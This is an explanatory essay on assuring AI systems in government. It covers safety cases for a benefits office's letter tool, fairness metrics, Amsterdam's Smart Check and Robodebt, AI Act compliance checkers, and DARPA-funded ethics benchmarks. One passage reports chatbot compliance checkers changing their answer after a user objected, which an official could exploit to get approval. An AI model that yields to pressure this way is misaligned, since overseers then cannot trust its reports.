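| The tool flags at least 95% of urgent letters | It flagged 197 of 200; the 95% interval for its miss rate ends at about 4% | The office drew the letters at random, so the result should carry over to the rest | Future post resembles the sample, and the labels are right |
| More than 80% of summaries are acceptable | Caseworkers accepted 168 of 200; 95% interval 79% to 89% | As above | Caseworkers notice omissions |
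| The tool cannot release a payment | A solver found no permitted request that would do so | The system refuses any request that the policy does not permit | The live system enforces the policy on every route |
| A bad summary does not decide a claim | Staff had opened the letter in 98% of sampled decisions | Someone who reads the letter can correct the summary | Staff who open a letter also read it |

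The table shows two weak points. The test of 200 summaries has still not settled the second claim. The fourth claim rests on a doubtful assumption, since a caseworker can open a letter and close it again. A single overall score would not show either problem.

Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. One defeater here might be that the sample contained no letters from people in hospital. The office could answer it by testing the system on such letters or by narrowing the claim to exclude them.

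Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the method in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored contract bids. There were no correct scores to compare against, so they claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the two human reviewers and 2.8% for the human and the model, both below the 5% limit.

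The researchers conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. If the 2.8% is a share of the 200 bids, its Wilson interval extends to about 6%, which is above the limit. Consistency is also poor evidence of fairness, because a person and a model can agree on an unfair score. The structure of the assurance case does make the gap between the claim and the evidence easy to find.

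### Marking a claim as stale

An assurance case describes a system at one moment, and the vendor may replace the model the following month. A *dynamic safety case* links each claim to current evidence so that software can detect when the two no longer match. Lee, Zhu and colleagues want all evidence to have a timestamp and a link to earlier versions. After an update, they would compare the new version with the old one on safety benchmarks and check that live measurements stay within preset limits.

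The office's pipeline could store with each piece of evidence the versions of everything it depends on, plus an expiry date. A nightly check might then run as follows:

```
for item in evidence:
    if item.versions != live_versions(item) or today > item.expiry:
        mark_stale(item)
        mark_stale(every claim that rests on item)
```

If the vendor changed the model, the pipeline would mark the first two claims in the table as stale, along with the top claim that depends on them. It could rerun the 200 urgent letters overnight and restore the first claim if the new model passed. The second claim would stay stale until caseworkers had judged some of the new summaries. The proof about payments would remain current because it depends on the access policy, not the model.

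The fourth claim shows the limit of this method, because software cannot be relied on to detect a dependency that people have not listed. If the new model writes more fluently, caseworkers may stop reading the letters. The pipeline would still treat the claim as current unless someone had recorded that staff behaviour might depend on the model.

Comparing versions can also give false comfort. Lee, Zhu and colleagues accept an update if tests find no statistically significant decline. With only 200 letters, a decline of several percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. The office should instead set the largest decline it could tolerate and require evidence that the actual decline is smaller.

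### Language models that draft and criticise cases

Writing these cases takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search a wildfire-monitoring system's documents and draft 70 cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 items of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) referred to a source document. Staff could use the other 49 to find gaps in the documentation.

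Citing a document does not prove that it supports the claim, and the researchers said they did not check whether the evidence was correct. They trained a second model to judge whether one statement supported another. It was right 88% of the time, but they tested it on at most 30 pairs, so its true accuracy could be as low as about 70%.

Models have also reviewed cases written by people. Yu and colleagues collected 960 reviews of four cases by four models. One model correctly reported that a medical pump's case gave no evidence for the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated". Another wrongly reported that a second claim with the same label also lacked support. Agreement between the models' ratings was close to what chance would produce, and slightly below it on nine of the 12 measures. Some of the errors arose because the models lacked documents that the cases referred to. Newer models have since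 replaced all four and may well do better, but they would need those documents too.

Experts also disagree about what makes a good objection. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of AI-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and a particle collider. For the cruise control, the experts gave the stated reason for doubt the same rating in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as chance would predict. The researchers trained software on defeaters that the experts had rated alike. Such software can copy the experts' shared judgments, but it has no correct answer to learn where they disagree.

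In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman of NASA (2025) reviewed 14 earlier works and concluded that none had shown the method to be effective. They point out that models may have reproduced published examples from their training data. They also doubt that the method saves much effort, because a model mainly saves typing and the hard part is the thinking. The newer studies measure references, ratings and agreement, but do not test whether officials make better decisions with an AI-drafted case than without one.

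Drafting a case by hand may have a value that these measures miss. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them, and that the struggle informs decision-makers. Officials who have tried and failed to justify a claim know where the case is weak, and they may not learn this from a polished draft. The office could reasonably let a model find documents, check references and suggest defeaters, but have staff write the argument.

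### An assurance process built on interviews

Some faults never appear in a system's documents. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which outside assessors interview everyone from senior leaders to the people a system affects, and collect data, code and test results. The assessors then grade both the work and its results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommend improvements.

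The researchers tried a prototype on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people involved with the tool, including three intended users. One of these users wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people and had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and knowledge was lost when people left. At a private company, the researchers found a document-tagging tool that had never been used because its developers had not properly consulted the intended users. One interviewee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A test harness could have confirmed that the tool tagged every document correctly without revealing that problem.

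These trials provide only early evidence. The researchers tested their own method, did not collect the systems' data or performance results, and interviewed nobody who needed housing. An experienced reviewer might have found the same problems without the framework. Interviews are also expensive, and one outside expert could not "fathom" any organisation submitting to such a review voluntarily. The benefits office might hold interviews before it buys a tool, when it can still change course easily, and rely on automated tests for routine updates.

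### Who decides that the argument is sufficient

Yu and colleagues explain that in safety-critical industries, two parties usually review an assurance case. The organisation that builds the system prepares and reviews the case. A certification authority then accepts the case if it finds no major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. Under M-25-21, a US agency does both jobs itself, and one of its officials signs to accept the risk.

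Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that government assurance bodies or accredited outsiders examine each case using a software validator. The validator could confirm that every claim has current evidence and that every reference leads to a real document. It could not determine whether the four claims about the letter tool together justify using it on 4,000 letters a day.

At the benefits office, the signing official would have to decide whether an unsettled score of 84% is good enough when caseworkers have the original letters. The independent reviewer might object that caseworkers will stop opening the letters by spring. The official should record that objection in the assurance case, with the reason for accepting or rejecting it, so that the next reviewer can compare the prediction with what caseworkers did.

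## Why legal compliance resists automated checking

The benefits office's assurance case would also need claims about legal compliance, some of which are easy to check. If the law requires the office to tell claimants that it uses AI and to delete scanned letters after two years, software can search the outgoing post for the notice and check every night for scans that are too old. But if the law allows the office to intrude on claimants' privacy only as far as is proportionate, software can't determine from any log whether the office has complied.

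Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which set exact conditions ("delete after two years"), from *standards*, which leave room for judgment ("keep no longer than necessary"). Even a duty that looks like a rule usually requires some judgment.

| Duty | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the claimant | The office sent a notice, and when | Whether the claimant could understand it |
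| Delete letters after two years | No older copy remains in the listed systems | Whether an open appeal justifies keeping one |
| Assess the impact before launch | A signed assessment predates the launch | Whether it identified the right harms |
| Answer appeals within a reasonable time | The number of days each appeal took | Whether 40 days is reasonable for someone facing eviction |
| Investigate only as far as is proportionate | How many people the office investigated and what it found | Whether the results justify the intrusion |

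Software can supply many of the facts a legal standard depends on. To decide whether a measure is proportionate, European courts generally consider whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether the burden is too heavy for the benefit. A trial can show how many overpayments a tool finds and how many a milder method would find, but not how many needless home visits are acceptable to recover one overpayment.

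The office can turn a legal standard into a rule of its own, for example by promising to answer every appeal within 30 days. A machine can then check whether each answer met the deadline. A court may still decide that 30 days was unreasonable for a tenant who was about to lose her flat, so meeting the office's rule is only evidence of meeting the legal standard.

### Fair on one measure, unfair on another

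To test for discrimination, software can compare groups of people in seconds, but deciding what to compare is hard. Suppose the office tests a second tool, which flags claims for possible fraud, on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 100 people need a review, and in group B, 300 do. The tool flags 80% of the people who need a review and 10% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
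|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Missed | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Rightly left alone | 810 | 630 |
| Flags that are right | 47% | 77% |
| Share of the group flagged | 17% | 31% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 9% | 7% |

The error rates are equal, so by that measure the tool is fair. But a flag on someone in group A is more likely to be wrong than right, while a flag on someone in B is right 77% of the time. This follows from the formula for the share of flags that are right:

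```
p × c / ( p × c + (1 − p) × w )
```

Here p is the share of the group that needs a review, c is the share of those people the tool catches, and w is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. If c and w are the same for both groups but p differs, the results must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone who needs a review.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is a warning sign. In the trial, 69% of group B avoid a flag, against 83% of group A, so the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes. If the office instead compares the shares flagged, 17% of group A and 31% of group B, the ratio is 0.55 and the tool fails.

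Regulators wrote the rule for hiring, where being selected is the good outcome. In a fraud check, the good outcome is not being flagged, which favours the first calculation, the ratio of unflagged shares. But that ratio can hide a large gap when most people are not flagged. If the tool flagged 1% of group A and 15% of group B, the ratio would be 0.86, a comfortable pass, although people in B would be 15 times as likely to face a review.

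Each measure protects different people. Equal error rates protect honest claimants from a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because of their group. If flags are equally accurate for both groups, caseworkers have no reason to take a flag on one group less seriously. Flagging an equal share of each group would matter most if officials doubted that 300 people in group B really needed a review. That number could be too high if investigators had looked harder at group B for years, because they would have found more errors there and the labels would reflect the extra scrutiny.

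Officials also have to decide who should bear the burden of a change. To raise the ratio of flagged shares to 0.8 by withdrawing flags from group B, the office would have to withdraw 98 of the 310. If it chose them at random, about 76 would belong to people who needed a review. It could instead flag more people in group A, nearly all of whom would need no review. Either way, it would treat people differently because of their group, which may itself be unlawful. Legislators, courts and accountable officials should make these choices, not whoever configures the test harness.

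### The argument that fairness cannot be automated

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that EU discrimination law depends too much on context for a program to apply it. The paper mostly concerns *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to identify the disadvantaged group, find a comparable group that fared better, and show the disadvantage with evidence. The other side can then try to justify the rule. Judges decide each of these points case by case.

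Even the choice of which groups to compare can be a legal question. In one pension case, a man argued that a rule disadvantaged him through the combination of his age and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held that the combination could not amount to discrimination if neither ground amounted to discrimination on its own. An automated test could easily report results for gay men over 60, but under that ruling a gap between their results and other people's might not count as discrimination.

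The right comparison also depends on whom the disputed rule covers. The Court rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the rule applied to all of Germany. A German court accepted figures for Bavaria alone in a case where the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants.

There is no fixed threshold either. Judges have found discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or nearly 88% of the people affected, and an adviser to the Court thought 60% would probably be too low. More often, judges use phrases such as "considerably more". A smaller gap may be enough if it has lasted for years.

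Judges sometimes need no statistics. The Court found it enough that an employer's job advertisement indicated the company would not hire immigrants. Algorithms rarely leave such plain evidence. A claimant flagged by the invented tool can't see how it treats anyone else and may never suspect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues therefore want better statistics, though they think judges must interpret them.

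One proposed standard measure, *conditional demographic disparity*, compares a group's share of the bad outcomes with its share of the good ones, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the invented trial, group B makes up 64.6% of the people flagged and 45.4% of those not flagged, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Suppose the office now separates people with steady earnings from those whose earnings change from month to month.

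| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | B's share of those flagged | B's share of those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady earnings | 80 of 800 | 40 of 400 | 33% | 33% |
| Irregular earnings | 90 of 200 | 270 of 600 | 75% | 75% |

The gap disappears in both rows. Group B receives more flags only because more of its members have irregular earnings. The legal question is whether that excuses the office. Irregular earnings may well lead to more mistakes on claim forms, but a judge might decide that the office should have improved the form. The measure would at least give both sides the same figures to argue about. But someone must still choose the categories, and that choice can make a gap appear or vanish.

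Judges' discretion has its own problems. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness metrics with the Court's reasoning and finds that lawyers and computer scientists often leave their normative assumptions unstated. Wachter and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that too much flexibility lets an organisation that discriminates choose whichever metric suits it.

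A more practical objection is that a public body waiting for the law to settle on a threshold may measure nothing. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. NFHA and its co-signatories, by contrast, asked NIST to consider performance figures for each protected group in high-stakes uses. Wachter and colleagues make a strong case against automating the legal judgment, but an agency can still calculate these figures automatically.

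Counting requires data on ethnicity, disability and other sensitive traits, which European privacy law restricts. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, reports that the July amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam analysed its Smart Check model for bias. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications to pass to investigators. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age, and the city chose a type of model that let people inspect how it produced its scores. The city listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the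 new approach in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

Investigators in Amsterdam can request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city therefore decided that its model should wrongly flag the same share of people in each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated several other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
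|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that staff had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged even more of them than the table shows.

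In its first test, in May 2022, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few public bodies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among applicants whom staff had cleared, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents,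 whom the model already treated worse, and everyone else.

Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. If groups differ in how many people need a review, an imperfect tool cannot treat them equally on every measure, but a very unfair tool can still become fairer on all of them. For example, if the invented tool had wrongly flagged 60% of the honest claimants in group A, cutting that to 10% would have narrowed the gaps between groups in error rates, the accuracy of flags and the share of people flagged.

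From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on live applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations while barely improving the chance that an investigation would find something. The city shelved it that November.

Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the score that triggered an investigation was probably too low. This explains the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence intervals, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. The city also couldn't compare the pilot with its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them completely. It could have made that comparison by leaving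 a random tenth of applications with caseworkers.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had objected on other grounds before the first test. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Both sides could have accepted all of these figures and still disagreed. The council objected to scoring applicants at all, so removing all bias from the model would not have resolved its objection.

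### Robodebt

Unlike Smart Check, which made poor predictions, Australia's Robodebt scheme made none. Its software did the calculation that officials had designed, but the government had no lawful basis for treating the result as a debt.

The scheme ran from the mid-2010s until 2019. It took a person's income from annual tax records and spread it evenly over the period of employment, often all 26 fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the welfare agency treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

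A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. The student correctly reports no income and receives the full amount. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of A$5,850.

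Every step of this calculation would pass an automated test, and could even be formally proved correct. But Australian law based these benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, and an annual average is no evidence of fortnightly earnings unless they were steady.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt it had raised through averaging was invalid. When the same court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had claimed these debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

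The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the social services department's lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A compliance form with a box for "legal advice obtained" would have been complete despite this warning. The benefits office should therefore record the conclusion of any legal advice as well as its date, and have a named official respond to it in writing. If a tribunal later rejects a decision for lack of legal authority, the pipeline should alert someone who can suspend the system.

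### COMPL-AI's benchmarks for the AI Act

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derives tests for language models from the EU's AI Act, but much of the legal meaning is lost in the process. It translates six principles in the Act, such as transparency and fairness, into technical requirements, matches those requirements with existing benchmarks, and converts every result to a score from 0 to 1.

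| Requirement | What the 2024 version measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI | Whether the model denies being human in 74 scenarios | Whether the agency tells the public that it uses AI |
| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | Whether a caseworker can interpret a particular output |
| Absence of discrimination | Whether a person's sex affects the model's judgment of their income, and whether recommendations change with protected traits | Whether a real decision puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage |
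| Explainability | Nothing, for lack of adequate tools | Everything |
| Human oversight | Nothing, because the duty concerns the whole system | Everything |

Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and state that COMPL-AI is not an official audit. They tested 12 models, all now old. Every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and 0 for traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark.

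The overall score is a simple average, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 0.84. Without the privacy and data governance area, where it scored 1.00, its average would have been 0.80. Averaging is also a poor model of legal duties, because an agency that discriminates can't make up for it by producing little toxic text.

The current version of *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, runs on the Inspect toolkit and includes newer, harder benchmarks. The developers are still revising it and warn that its scores are not comparable with those from the first version. It currently has no benchmark for privacy, copyright or watermarking. The benefits office could use it to screen a model before buying, but would still have to test the letter tool itself.

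### Questionnaires that check compliance

Most tools meant to check compliance with the AI Act don't test the system itself. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them, including COMPL-AI and the European Commission's own checker. Eight are online questionnaires in which users describe their system and receive a report. One of these had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

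| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency towards the public | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, documentation, records, human oversight and accuracy | 4 or 5 for each |
| Deployers' duties | 5 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 3 |
| Registration | 3 |

The checkers do best where the law resembles a decision tree. A few questions may be enough to place a system in a risk category, but a yes-or-no answer can't establish that its training data is suitable. The Act places the two duties at the bottom of the table on public bodies for certain uses, so a government agency is more likely than most users to receive an incomplete answer.

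Careless wording can make even classification go wrong. The Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies to law enforcement in public places. One checker mentioned only "real-time biometric identification" and labelled any system with that feature as prohibited. A private company with a lawful system therefore had to give an inaccurate answer to continue. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

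Tao and colleagues also ran six invented systems through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not give the user a step to carry out. Some hedging is justified because the answer may depend on facts the checker doesn't have. A good report would state which fact is missing and how it would change the result. Confident wording isn't a reliable sign of quality either, since the checker that mislabelled biometric systems hedged least.

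Chatbot checkers can also give inconsistent answers. One checker classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. An official who wants a project approved could keep objecting until the checker gave a favorable answer. The study did not establish the correct legal answer for every report, and its sample dates from September 2025, so some of the tools may have improved since.

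A language model could instead read a system's technical documents and assess whether it complies. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) provides an open dataset for measuring how well models do this, because no standard method existed. Even a model that scores well can't check whether the documents describe the system accurately if it reads nothing else.

Yorke points out that providers assess their own conformity for many of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so an outsider may never review a wrong classification. The benefits office could reduce this risk with little effort by having two people complete the same questionnaire separately and keeping both sets of answers. If one says that the letter tool influences decisions about claims and the other says that it only sorts the post, the office can refer the disagreement to its lawyer.

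## What benchmarks for ethical behaviour can show

Anyone who tests a system for ethical behaviour has to supply the standard as well as the test, because no body rules on ethics the way a court can eventually rule on whether a welfare tool broke the law. The most direct government attempt is by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which is funding numerical benchmarks for the ethical behaviour of autonomous weapons.

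### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked researchers to measure both how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a given system is to act in it. The programme does not build weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it considers them the most demanding one.

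Engineers use technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s, to describe how close an invention is to practical use. ASIMOV's researchers would define levels modelled on these for the Defense Department's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. A benchmark should be able to assess 80% of scenarios after the first year and 95% after the second. When testers make small changes to a scenario, it should return the correct level in 68% of trials, rising to 95%. But DARPA's worked example measures consistency rather than correctness. In it, 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same score, and the result is 60%, so a benchmark that gave the same wrong score 50 times would get 100%. Someone has to judge the scenario independently to establish whether a level is correct. The outside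 advisory group that DARPA planned on ethical, legal and societal implications could do some of this.

DARPA had awarded seven contracts by December 2024, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025.

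DARPA planned 24 months of work, so contracts from late 2024 would run until about the end of 2026. In January 2026, the programme's web page, *ASIMOV*, still described the benchmarks as future work and gave no end date.

(Google researchers have used the same name for an unrelated set of tests for robots, in Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues' *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).)

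### How REBAR builds and rates a mission

The most detailed public result is a benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe in *REBAR*. They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but several of them work at Kitware, which holds a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract.

They first broke the five principles into 43 testable attributes, then into 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 *observables*, which are things a simulator can log. For example, the attribute "object detection" leads to the behaviour "detecting task-relevant objects" and then to the observable "detecting a specific vehicle".

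A tester describes a mission in ordinary language and can include ranges, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. Software built on a language model turns the description into simulator settings. A second program can produce tens of thousands of versions of the mission by varying conditions such as the weather, GPS quality and the number of bystanders. The system under test carries out each version in the simulator, and a scoring program reads the logs.

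Each observable has a table that converts conditions into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. Here is one of the researchers' examples for spotting vehicles from a drone, with each factor's difficulty taken from their table.

| Factor | Setting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours until solar noon | 5 | about 66 |
| Rain level | 1 | 20 |
| Fog level | 2 | 30 |
| Altitude | 3,000 metres | about 51 |
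| **Mission** | | **20** |

The mission gets the lowest of the four ratings. This is a cautious way to score a success, because a drone that passes gets credit only for the easiest condition it faced. But it makes failures hard to interpret. If the tester turned the fog up to its maximum, the mission would still rate 20, and a drone that saw nothing would appear to have failed an easy test.

All four factors make a vehicle harder to see without making the decision harder. DARPA's call for proposals stated that the objective was to measure ethical reasoning over complex engagements, rather than how well algorithms detect objects. Diller and colleagues could fairly reply that a drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may kill the passengers, and they also vary how many civilians are nearby. Still, under this table, a radar parked beside a hospital on a clear day would count as easy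 because it is easy to see, even though deciding whether to attack it is hard.

### When a failure raises the score

The system passes or fails each observable. In one example, the drone passes if it detects an object in at least half of the camera frames that contain it. A pass earns a score roughly equal to the difficulty of the mission for that observable, adjusted slightly for how far the result was from the pass mark. A fail earns no score, so the score for a group of observables is the lowest score among those passed. The group's "confidence" is the share of observables passed, which is different from the statistical confidence in a 95% interval.

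Diller and colleagues give this example, with three observables and two runs.

| | First (difficulty 30) | Second (difficulty 80) | Third (difficulty 50) | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The system did worse in the second run, yet its score rose from 30 to 50. The researchers chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and the drop in confidence reveals the failure. But an official who compared two drones by score alone would choose the one that always failed its easiest check. A buyer should first set a minimum confidence, then compare scores only among systems that reach it.

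### A drone that ignored bystanders

Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on one simulated four-rotor drone, which had to find and report military targets such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty and reported results for five of the 43 attributes. The drone classified civilians, enemy forces and other objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in missions rated low in difficulty. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

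This finding is useful because a test of mission success alone would have missed it, but the 215 simulations may not have been needed to reach it. The drone acts on a target when it has detected it with confidence, seen it from several angles, and labelled it the same way from frame to frame. None of these conditions concerns bystanders, so someone who read the design could probably have predicted the result. REBAR would be more valuable for a system whose design the buyer cannot read. But it needs logs from inside the system, and DARPA's programme likewise requires algorithms that testers can at least partly inspect.

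The trial was also small. It averaged about 18 configurations per level, and even 18 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. The researchers tested only one drone, so they could not show that REBAR ranks better systems above worse ones, and they report no comparison with human judgments of the same missions. They acknowledge that breaking principles into observables takes a lot of expert work, and that a simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch works.

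### Weights that reverse a ranking

REBAR takes the lowest score among the observables passed, which avoids having to weight them. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, instead add ethical attributes together and have software choose the weights. They work at the University of New South Wales, and the Defense Department partly funded them.

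One example uses invented data for an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. The two attributes are force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. A higher total means the scenario is better suited to using the weapon.

| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
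|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 54% | 46% | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Simulation and an expert's forecast | 7% | 93% | 4.77 | **9.86** |

The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below about 46%.

The weights in the first row depend on how much each attribute's score varies from run to run. Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is similar in every scenario, because it then does little to tell the scenarios apart. But their formula does the opposite, giving more weight to attributes with higher *entropy*, a measure that is highest when the variance is spread evenly. Force protection has 74% of its variance in scenario 1 and 26% in scenario 2, while proportionality has a less even split of 20% and 80%, so force protection gets more weight. One simple way to reverse the formula is to subtract each entropy from its maximum.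 That gives weights of 38% for force protection and 62% for proportionality. The totals are then 8.2 for scenario 1 and 9.2 for scenario 2, so scenario 2 comes first.

The second row has a different problem. An attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from an expert's forecast of how the variance would split between the scenarios. For proportionality, the expert forecast a split of 10% and 90%. The simulation produced a split of 20% and 80%, which was enough to give proportionality a weight of 93%, although nobody had decided that it mattered 13 times as much as force protection. If the forecast had been exact, proportionality would have received no weight.

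Akay and colleagues would have people make the ethical judgments before and after the simulations. A commander first approves the measures and their ranges, and each range should reflect how much its measure matters. Software then explores thousands of situations, and the commander chooses among the few options it returns. This division makes sense for planning because nobody could judge every simulated choice. But the researchers also suggest that an autonomous weapon could derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire, which would remove the commander's final choice.

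### The case for putting ethics into numbers

Diller and colleagues object that existing frameworks for ethical AI are mostly qualitative and focus on designing systems rather than testing them. They want objective, repeatable measurements, so that users can learn a system's limits and others can hold people to account for misusing it.

Explicit rules are also easier to criticise. Anyone can find the contradiction in Akay and colleagues' weights because they published the formula, whereas a committee's unstated weighting would be much harder to examine. Repeatability is also useful because a developer who fixes the drone's behaviour near civilians can rerun the same 215 missions.

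Comparing systems is harder. Diller and colleagues let users adjust the difficulty tables to suit their own missions. If two agencies do this, a score of 40 may mean something different for each. To compare drones, the agencies would have to agree on one set of tables, and therefore on some of the ethics.

Even an unsuccessful programme could be informative. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

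### Agreement with experts

Some benchmarks use people's judgments as the answer key. A system can score higher than the average person who supplied the answers, but it would be strange to conclude that it is more ethical than those people. Suppose ten military ethicists decide what a drone should do in 100 scenarios. They all agree on 70 and split six to four on the other 30. The average ethicist matches the majority in 88 scenarios, so a drone that matches it in 95 scores higher.

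A single score of 95 also doesn't show which scenarios produced the five mismatches. If all five were among the split scenarios, the drone merely sided with a large minority of the ethicists, but if any were among the other 70, it did something that every ethicist rejected. The benchmark should report the two groups separately and keep the individual votes. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, especially if its members had the same training.

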